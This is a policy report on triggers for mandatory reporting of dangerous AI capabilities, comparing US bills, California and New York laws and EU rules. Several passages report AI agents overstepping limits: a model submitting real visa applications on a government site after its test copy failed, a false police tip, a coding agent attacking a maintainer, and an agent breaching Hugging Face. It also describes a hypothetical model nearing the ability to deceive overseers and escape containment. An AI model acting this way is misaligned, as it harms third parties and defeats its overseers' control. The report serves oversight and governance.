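# What should trigger a mandatory report of a newly discovered AI capability

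## What a capability report is and the parts of a reporting trigger

A capability report is a notice to a government that an AI model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, test new models for abilities such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. They can find a dangerous ability well before they release the model to the public. A government that knew of the result could use that time to warn power companies, brief its allies or ask the firms that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders more closely.

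In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked whether a laboratory that found a novel dangerous capability would tell the world, notify the government in confidence, or quietly patch the model before release. A mandatory rule takes that choice away, so it needs a reporting trigger, which is a condition that obliges the developer to report once it is met.

### Capabilities, incidents and vulnerabilities

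An incident is an event that caused real-world harm, or a near miss that could have, under the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). According to the paper, there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. US agencies have since defined one kind of incident. On 16 October 2026, the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued voluntary practices for handling a "super intelligence control incident". (An executive order now has agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) The term means that an AI agent took significant uninstructed actions that compromised the limits its operator had set, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.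 In May 2026, NIST slides had already sketched the distinction between control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, and ordinary cyber incidents, in which a computer system is the target.

An incident can happen without a dangerous capability, as an example in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) shows. Anthropic, a frontier developer, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model went to the State Department's public website and used the real form instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. This looks like a control incident under the new federal definition, which counts such events even when they affect nobody outside the developer. But filling in a visa form is not a dangerous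 capability, so a rule about capabilities would not have covered it.

The reverse case is a model that, in a sealed test, writes working attacks on the software that runs a water plant because its testers told it to. No one has lost control of anything and no harm has come close to happening, so an incident rule would not require a report, even though this is the finding a government would most want to hear about. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) bases its case for capability reports on this gap. Incident reports are valuable, it argues, but they do not prevent the most serious incidents from happening a first time.

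A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone can exploit. It may be in ordinary software or in the model's own safeguards, as with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions). Vulnerabilities have their own reporting channels, and Congress is considering another. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary national programme for AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. Capabilities and vulnerabilities are easy to confuse in cybersecurity, because a model with a dangerous cyber capability finds vulnerabilities in bulk. Vendors can fix each flaw it finds, but the model can still find more, and other developers may soon train models with the same ability.

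The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, also keeps the categories apart but draws a different conclusion. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists "capabilities of concern" as a category of information beside vulnerabilities and threats, and treats a briefing to government about a novel capability as voluntary information sharing. It reserves formal reporting for after a specific event. The Forum worries that broad mandatory triggers would discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early warnings. This is a serious argument, but the Forum's members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are also the companies that would have to report. Their sharing agreement, signed in March 2025, has so far run as a pilot among themselves, and in May 2026 the Forum was still looking at how to include government.

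### How developers find capabilities

Dangerous capabilities mostly come to light through evaluations, tests in which staff give the model a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, and score the result. In red-teaming, which is less structured, people with relevant expertise play the attacker and try to get harmful help from the model by any means they can think of. Both depend on elicitation, testers' efforts to draw out the model's best performance through better prompts, added tools or further training. A poor score is therefore much harder to interpret than a good one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

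People keep discovering a model's capabilities after its release. Independent researchers and ordinary users try things that no test team thought of, and they add scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools, keep notes or work with other copies of itself. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, cite work from that year in which teams of AI agents exploited previously unknown flaws in some real-world systems. They also warn that scaffolding may bring out abilities in weaker models that only the most advanced models show today. A harmless model can therefore become dangerous even if its developer changes nothing.

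Several people in the field interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues doubted that existing evaluations captured the risks they worried about. Others pointed out that an evaluation built for one company's model is hard to apply to another's. At the time, no public standard specified which evaluations a developer should run, beyond high-level government guidance. This is a problem for a reporting rule because two companies with equally dangerous models could hold quite different evidence about them, and only one might have anything to report.

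### Finders, coordinators and defenders

The most developed proposal for capability reports is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien and colleagues, which draws on interviews with 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks, academia and testing organisations. It borrows its structure from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the cybersecurity practice in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. The proposal covers "dual-use" capabilities, which could do serious harm but may also have defensive uses. It considers only US companies, law and government.

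The proposal has three roles. Finders are the people who first identify the capability, who may be the developer's own staff, contracted evaluators such as METR (a non-profit that tests frontier models), independent security researchers, or government testers. The coordinator is a clearing house, preferably inside government, that collects reports and passes on the important ones. Kraprayoon and colleagues sized this office for 100 to 1,000 reports a year. Defenders are those who can act on the danger, including government agencies, AI companies, providers of computing power and firms such as DNA manufacturers.

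Defenders' options depend on the danger. Governments can order tests of similar models to find out whether the ability is widespread, press the developer to protect the model against theft, tighten export controls, or warn other countries. Developers can restrict who uses the model or pause its release, and compute providers can refuse to host it. In cybersecurity, defenders can also use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems.

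O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case. A developer discovers partway through a training run that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, and tells the coordinator. The cybersecurity agency confirms the result and escalates it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Federal agencies then work with the developer to find and patch flaws across several sectors. A year later an adversary builds a comparable model and attacks with it, but achieves very little.

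This is a best case. The paper acknowledges that defenders gain time only if malicious actors either do not know the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. A leak, a stolen copy of the model or a boastful post online can end that advantage. Not every dangerous capability is also useful for defence. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who patch them, but a model that helps design pathogens may not help vaccine development as much.

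*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario with no reporting channel. Evaluations show that a model is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably and can find flaws in the software that contains it. The company uses the model internally anyway because it fears that a less careful rival will overtake it. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact or when anyone would take them seriously, and the evidence stays inside the company.

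The interviews suggested that people might not recognise a reportable capability when they saw one, though both scenarios assume they would. O'Brien and colleagues took their definition from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which referred to high performance at tasks that pose a "serious risk" to security or public safety. Its examples were substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of flaws, and permitting a model to evade human control through deception. Many interviewees independently called such definitions too vague, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as one of the more robust points of consensus they found. They expected vague definitions to lead companies afraid of liability to report too much, and companies unsure whether legal protections covered a given report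 to withhold it. They wanted future definitions to specify which levels of ability amount to a serious risk, and to consider adding other abilities, such as persuasion and long-term planning. They also observed that nobody had set deadlines for reporting.

### The four parts of a trigger

Besides defining what is reportable, a trigger has to settle who must report, how sure they must be and how fast they must act. Section 2(b)(1) of the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, addresses all four in one sentence. It gives a "covered model developer" 7 days to report to the Secretary of Commerce, starting on the date when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that "reportable activity" has occurred in relation to a covered model. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill, H.R. 9477, on 25 June 2026. It is not law. Congress had not passed any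 federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The duty to report would fall on each "covered model developer." The Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set the "capability or other thresholds" that identify which models, and which developers, could pose significant risks. In setting them, the Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model has the capabilities that the bill makes reportable. This is slightly circular, because a model with an unexpected ability may fall outside the list, and the report that would have put it there is then not compulsory. A threshold based on training compute, the approach that O'Brien and colleagues found policymakers relying on in 2024, avoids this circularity but is only a rough guide to danger. The duty would also cover companies that substantially modify a covered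 model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), if the change brings the model up to a threshold. Independent researchers and contracted evaluators, who count as finders in the 2024 proposal, would not have to report to the government unless they were also developers.

The bill requires reports of "reportable activity", which it defines with a list that mixes events, such as the theft of a model, with capabilities in cyberattack and weapons development. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office described a duty to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The bill's word "occurred" suits a theft, which happens on a particular day, but it is less clear when an ability to attack power stations has "occurred". It might be when training finished, when a tester first saw the ability, or when someone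 confirmed it. Another provision requires the report to give the date when the developer discovered the information. This suggests that the date of discovery counts, but the drafters could have said so explicitly.

"Knows, or reasonably believes" is the standard of belief. If the standard were knowledge alone, a developer could wait for conclusive tests before reporting. Reasonable belief requires it to report once the evidence would persuade a sensible person, though a bare suspicion is not enough. The bill does not define whose belief matters. This could decide the outcome in a large company, where a red-teamer may be convinced weeks before the executive who signs the reports. Belief about a capability also covers both whether the model can do the task and whether its doing so would be dangerous, and a developer could be sure of one while doubting the other.

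The last part is the reporting deadline, which this bill sets at 7 days at most, with faster reports where serious harm is imminent or under way. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a full analysis is complete, because they produce unreliable reports. The bill partly addresses this objection. A first report need contain only what the developer knows at the time, with supplements to follow, and the Secretary must write rules that allow for incomplete facts.

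When a reporting clock starts can matter more than how long it runs. Hoefer recounts another episode, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police, who heard in early October, complained of a delay of roughly two months. A clock that starts when the developer forms a belief would not have prevented most of that delay, because nearly all of it came before anyone at the company had noticed. A dangerous capability can also go unnoticed, and for longer, since no outsider receives anything that might prompt a question.

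### Three candidate triggers

Proposals for capability reports differ mainly over what should trigger the duty to report. One candidate is a capability threshold, a named level of ability in a risk domain such as cyberattack or biology. The developer tests the model against that level and reports if the model reaches it. Legislators could also set the threshold below the level they regard as dangerous, so that the report arrives while there is still time to prepare. The House bill's cyberattack provision describes the level in words, without a score or benchmark. It covers capabilities that could materially help attacks on important systems at a "scale, speed, or level of sophistication" that poses serious risks.

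Another candidate is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available resources, such as the internet, textbooks and older models. Those resources form the baseline, so a model that only repeats dangerous facts found in any university library might not count. The bill takes this approach for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, where the capability must provide "uplift to actors that would not otherwise possess such capabilities". The executive order's phrase about lowering the barrier for non-experts rests on the same idea.

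The remaining candidate is expert suspicion before confirmation. The developer reports while the full evaluation is still running, for example because a biologist on the red team thinks the model's advice is better than it should be or because a partial test gives a worrying result. The government is notified earlier, but on weaker evidence. Unlike a threshold or a measure of uplift, suspicion changes how sure the developer must be and leaves open what it must be sure about. A law could therefore combine it with either, for example by requiring a report as soon as qualified staff suspect that a model has reached a named threshold.

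## What current laws and bills require developers to report

The frontier AI laws in force focus mostly on incidents. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a contained test, without anyone being hurt or anything getting out of control, usually does not have to report it urgently. Governments learn about capabilities more slowly, through risk summaries that developers send every few months, documents they publish or hand over at release and, in the European Union, notices that a model has reached the frontier.

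Three American proposals, none of which is law, would change this to different degrees. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would widen the list of reportable incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, would make dangerous capabilities themselves reportable. The third is a draft called the AEGIS Act, which Anthropic circulated to members of Congress in October 2026. The table shows how the proposals and existing laws stood in early December 2026.

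| Law or bill | What is reportable | Must harm have occurred? | Is a capability alone enough? | Clock | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, deception of the developer | Yes, except for deception | No | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A list close to California's | As in California | No | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
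| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law | Yes | No | 15 days at most for high-risk systems; "without undue delay" for the most advanced models | In force for the most advanced models; postponed for high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, model notification | A general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" | No | Yes, but only general capability | 2 weeks | In force |
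| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including theft of weights; risk reports on each model | Not for theft of weights | Not as an incident; the model report covers it | 2 to 15 days, by type of incident | Voluntary, in use |
| FRONTIER Act | California's four kinds of incident, without the injury conditions | Only for harm from a catastrophic risk | No | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | House bill, under revision |
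| AI Incident Reporting Act | Loss-of-control behaviour, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, near misses | No | Yes, on the better reading | 7 days at most | House bill, no reported progress |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Critical safety incidents; "imminent enumerated risk" found by outside evaluators | Not for evaluators' reports | Only if it creates an imminent and very large risk | 72 hours for evaluators | Private draft, under revision |

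### State laws and the injury condition

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model, or started to train one, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

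- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

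A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few specified ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

California's law requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to injury, which makes the requirement almost useless as a warning. Thieves rarely hurt anyone while copying weights. Any harm comes later, perhaps months later and in another country, and the developer may never be able to trace it to the stolen model. The state could do the most with a report on the day of the theft, before the law requires one.

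The deception clause is the only one of the four that does not require harm. It is the closest to a capability trigger because the evidence concerns what the model can do, but it applies only if the model has actually deceived its developer. It also exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is where a developer is most likely to first discover the ability.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's definitions closely but gives developers 72 hours to report, where California gives them 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier safety law, SB 315. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would replace all three state laws with federal rules (reported in Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*,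 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its four kinds of critical safety incident match California's almost word for word, except that theft of weights and loss of control count even if no one is injured. The bill also sets a shorter deadline than California's, requiring a developer to report within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Reports go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

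If an intruder copies a model's weights on Monday and the company's security staff find convincing evidence of it on Thursday, but nobody has been hurt, SB 53 requires no report. The FRONTIER Act would require one by Sunday.

The bill does not define "loss of control", which matters more once the injury condition is gone. The term clearly covers an agent that copies itself to an outside server, but a cautious lawyer might also report an agent that fills in the wrong web form, because its operator did not intend that either. The Under Secretary could require more information in each report by regulation, but the definition of an incident is in the bill itself.

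Removing the injury condition still does not make capabilities reportable. If a model designs a working pathogen for its testers, nobody has stolen the model, lost control of it or been deceived by it, and no one is ill. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a framework that identifies thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to assess each model against them. But reaching a threshold is not on the list of critical safety incidents, so it would not trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes. The Secretary would have to judge a future risk, but the urgent reports that might inform that judgment mostly cover events that have already happened.

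The bill's future is unsettled. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package might be ready for a floor vote in December. On 19 November his co-author, Trahan, published a section-by-section outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December.

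### A stress test of triggers that wait for harm

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined what rules of this kind miss. They did not test the laws directly. They built their own framework for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention, drawing on AI regulation and on reporting rules in health, finance, aviation and other fields. It has eight criteria, applied in order like a flowchart:

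1. whether AI was a cause
2. whether the incident is in scope
3. whether it belongs to a short list that warrants immediate escalation (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of weights, or loss of control)
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents
5. what kind of harm occurred and how severe it was
6. whether the harm is spreading across borders
7. whether it does permanent damage that crosses borders
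8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness

The team applied the framework to ten documented incidents, classifying each as "escalate", "alert" or "discard", then varied the facts to see what would change the result. Five were classified as "escalate": an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding tool, mass production of sexualised deepfakes, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and the seeding of AI training data with Russian disinformation. Two were classified as "alert": an exposed database at a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The other three were classified as "discard": an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, military targeting systems, and a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities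 to violent conversations before a school shooting.

Their main finding for this subject is that triggers which need confirmed harm miss risks that are visible earlier. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or see its weights leave the building, without ever seeing the result, because the harm happens outside its systems. Outsiders who could see the harm know nothing about the event that led to it. Gomez and colleagues argue that a report should come before harm when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the risk and its consequences. They found that only SB 53's deception clause currently works without confirmed harm. (For the theft clause they cite section 1107, from the law's whistleblower rules, which also counts property damage. The reporting duty has its own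 definition, which counts only death or bodily injury.)

The ten incidents lend this finding only modest support. None involved stolen weights or confirmed help with a weapon, and only the espionage campaign met the test for immediate escalation. The argument rests mostly on the legal texts, where it is convincing because SB 53 states its injury condition explicitly. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that other assessors might have classified the incidents differently. And they cover events that occur in real use, not dangers that a red team finds before release. So the paper makes a good case for dropping the injury condition from rules on theft and loss of control, but requiring reports of a capability that nobody has yet used needs a further argument.

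The exercise also exposed a gap in the middle of the scale. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are clear, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would meet neither. Harms that build up slowly were even harder to classify because each interaction looks minor by itself. The framework covered the deepfake and chatbot cases only by grouping many small events together, which SB 53 does not provide for.

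### Periodic risk summaries

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both provide a second way for the government to learn of a capability. SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they inform the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

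The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same provision, but the Under Secretary must agree to any different schedule. It applies to developers that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill also lets these developers report catastrophic risk from any of their models through a confidential channel, but only the summaries of internal use are mandatory.

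These summaries can include information that incident reports leave out. A catastrophic risk concerns harm that has not happened yet, so a serious assessment has to consider what a model could do. Internal use also covers the period between the end of training and public release, when a developer may already be using the model for its own research.

This requirement has serious limits, however. If a developer finds a dangerous ability the day after it sends a summary, the state may not hear about it for three months. The law also requires a summary only of the assessments the developer has chosen to make, and does not prescribe which tests to run. The focus on internal use also affects which abilities the summaries reveal. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen poses little danger while only the company's own researchers can use it, so an honest summary might rate the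 risk as low. An ability to attack networks or speed up AI research is more likely to appear, since the company's own agents could misuse it.

The pathogen model would instead become known at release. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require developers to publish a transparency report, including the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, when they deploy a new frontier model. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact the public version but requires them to send the full text to the Under Secretary. But the report may appear on the same day as the model, which leaves DNA suppliers and health agencies no time to prepare. Very large developers would also undergo regular reviews by licensed outside verifiers, whose findings go to the Under Secretary.

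President Biden's 2023 executive order also used regular reporting. It required developers of the largest models to give the Commerce Department information on their training, security and red-team results. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 to make these reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and Commerce never finalised the rule.

### Europe's notice of high-impact capabilities

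Among the laws in the table, only the EU AI Act has a reporting duty already in force that a capability alone can trigger. The duty applies to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once the model has these capabilities or the developer knows that it will.

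Under the notification rule, the European Commission can receive a notice before training has finished, earlier than any American law or bill discussed here would require. But the notice contains very little information about danger. The Commission learns that a model is among the most capable in the world, and the developer may argue that the model nonetheless poses no systemic risk. If testers discover six months later that the model can hack into power stations, the rule does not require a second notice, because the model's status has not changed.

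The Act's incident rules depend on harm. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" results such as death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights also count, which Gomez and colleagues treat as a partial exception to the harm requirement. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in recruitment and medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The duties on high-risk systems will now start only in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into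 Force* (2026). Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty, already in force, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, fills in some of what the Act leaves out. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk and requires signatories to adopt a safety framework that includes "evaluation triggers", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. Signatories must report theft of model weights within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured, which is closer to the FRONTIER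 Act's approach than to the AI Act's.

Signatories give the AI Office a model report by the time they release a model. The report describes what the model can do, how they tested it and why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined, for example because new tools or further training have changed the model's capabilities. This is fairly close to a duty to report a newly discovered capability, but revising a long document takes time, and a developer could decide that its justification still holds after the discovery.

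### The AI Incident Reporting Act, clause by clause

Three clauses of H.R. 9477 cover capabilities themselves. Under clause (C), on cyberattacks, a developer would have to report a model even if criminals could already get the same help elsewhere, provided the scale, speed or sophistication could pose serious risks. Clause (E), on weapons, applies only if the model gives more help than is otherwise available.

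Clause (D) covers evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown an ability to materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI, where the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The word "unprompted" narrows the clause considerably. Researchers use models by asking them to do things, so a model that did a year's worth of engineering on request might never trigger it. The drafters may have wanted to catch models that start improving AI systems on their own initiative. If so, the clause addresses behaviour more than ability, and a government relying on it could miss a large acceleration in AI research carried out entirely under instruction.

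The reporting duty applies to "activity" that has "occurred", which doesn't fit an ability well. A company that wanted to stay silent could argue that nothing occurs until someone uses the ability, in which case clauses (C) and (E) would cover only incidents.

That reading is possible but weak. The bill defines reportable activity as "any of the following" and then lists capabilities, so a listed capability is an activity by definition. The report must describe the relevant "incident, behavior, or capability". A final clause lets the Commerce Secretary add "any other capability, incident, or combination of circumstances" by regulation. Clause (A), on models that evade human control, exempts some behaviour that appeared only in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The capability clauses have no such exemption, which implies that test results count. Congress could settle this by requiring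 a report when a developer learns that a model has a listed capability.

A more practical weakness is that the duty applies only to models the Secretary has designated, so it covers none until the Secretary has written the regulations. The text permits the Secretary to designate models by name or to designate every model that meets a threshold. If the Secretary designates them by name, a model that has just finished training will not be on the list, and its developer will have no duty to report what its testers find. Most new capabilities turn up in new models, so the regulations would need to cover a model automatically once it meets a threshold, preferably while it is still in training.

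The bill would also require developers to report near misses. Gomez and colleagues noted that no binding AI framework does this. Clause (F) covers an incident or harm that was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but was prevented by luck or by someone other than the developer. It does not apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the incident or harm. The clause does not fit capabilities well, because it is hard to say what a near miss would be for a capability.

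The bill would also require the Secretary to inform ten named congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving any supplemental report. Penalties would run to $2 million per violation, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure, with each day counted as a separate violation. The bill would limit the use of reports as evidence against the company that files them.

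Moran introduced the bill on 25 June, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reported that day. The article cites Reuters reporting that he believed a separate reporting bill could win more support from both parties than a broad package. News coverage up to early December shows no further action on the bill. In November, Moran became a co-chair of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members plan to help write AI bills.

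### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department and would override state rules on incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The rules in the policy framework behind the draft cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

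The draft's closest equivalent to a capability report would come from outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, not from developers. Evaluators would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator could therefore report before any harm had occurred. But requiring the risk to be imminent could exclude some dangerous capabilities, since a model that could help make a pathogen does not put anyone in imminent danger until somebody tries to make one.

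Critics focused mainly on the powers to stop a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also thought it was weaker but called it "pretty reasonable", CNA reported. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, four days after the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

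On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a newer outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that it includes mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, testing backed by government authority to block unsafe models, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei now wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, which reverses the October position. Assessments of internal training would reveal dangerous capabilities much earlier than incident reports, provided the law also required companies to hand over the results promptly.

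### Other proposals and the new Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced with Moran on 23 July, would require reports of incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that companies offer to others, so it would not cover a capability discovered in a test. It might not cover the event that prompted the bill either. An autonomous agent breached the AI platform Hugging Face, but the breach began inside an OpenAI evaluation of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out. Moran also sponsors another bill, which appears to depend on what developers find in tests.

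A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell would have developers promptly report "material AI safety and security incidents", including dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Crowell & Moring. Like H.R. 9477, it awkwardly classes a capability as an incident, but the intention is clear. A Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers, S. 5601, may be broader still. Companies with large AI contracts would have 72 hours to notify the Defense Department of any information, incident or development that presents an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A worrying test result would seem to qualify as "information". The duty would apply only to companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in contracts.

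The government could also test models itself. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine a model for cyber and weapons capabilities before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 already provides for voluntary access of up to 30 days. Such reviews would catch capabilities that are present at release and that the agency knows to look for. They would be less useful for models that companies use only internally, or for capabilities discovered a year later.

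All of these bills expire if Congress does not pass them before the next Congress convenes in January 2027, though sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. President Trump, who can veto a bill, has warned that strict rules could slow American progress in AI.

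## Reporting when a model crosses a capability threshold

H.R. 9477 would leave the Secretary of Commerce to decide which "capability or other thresholds" bring a model under the reporting duty. AI companies already use thresholds of this kind to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine. These policies also served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A reporting law could use the same thresholds, provided someone outside the company can tell when a model has reached one.

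### How a threshold trigger works

Building a threshold trigger takes five steps. In an invented example for cyberattack, they might look like this:

1. Name a domain, here attacks on computer networks.
2. Define a level in words: the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help.
3. Choose tests that stand in for the level, such as ten practice networks with realistic defences.
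4. Set a score: the model gets into at least three of the ten.
5. Fix a schedule for retesting, for example every three months and after any major upgrade.

The developer runs the tests and files a capability report if the model reaches the threshold score. Step 2 only describes the danger, while the tests and the score let two people check the same model and reach the same answer. Most company policies stop at step 2. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) found that only xAI had named the benchmarks it would use, and even xAI had not decided which scores would lead to which response.

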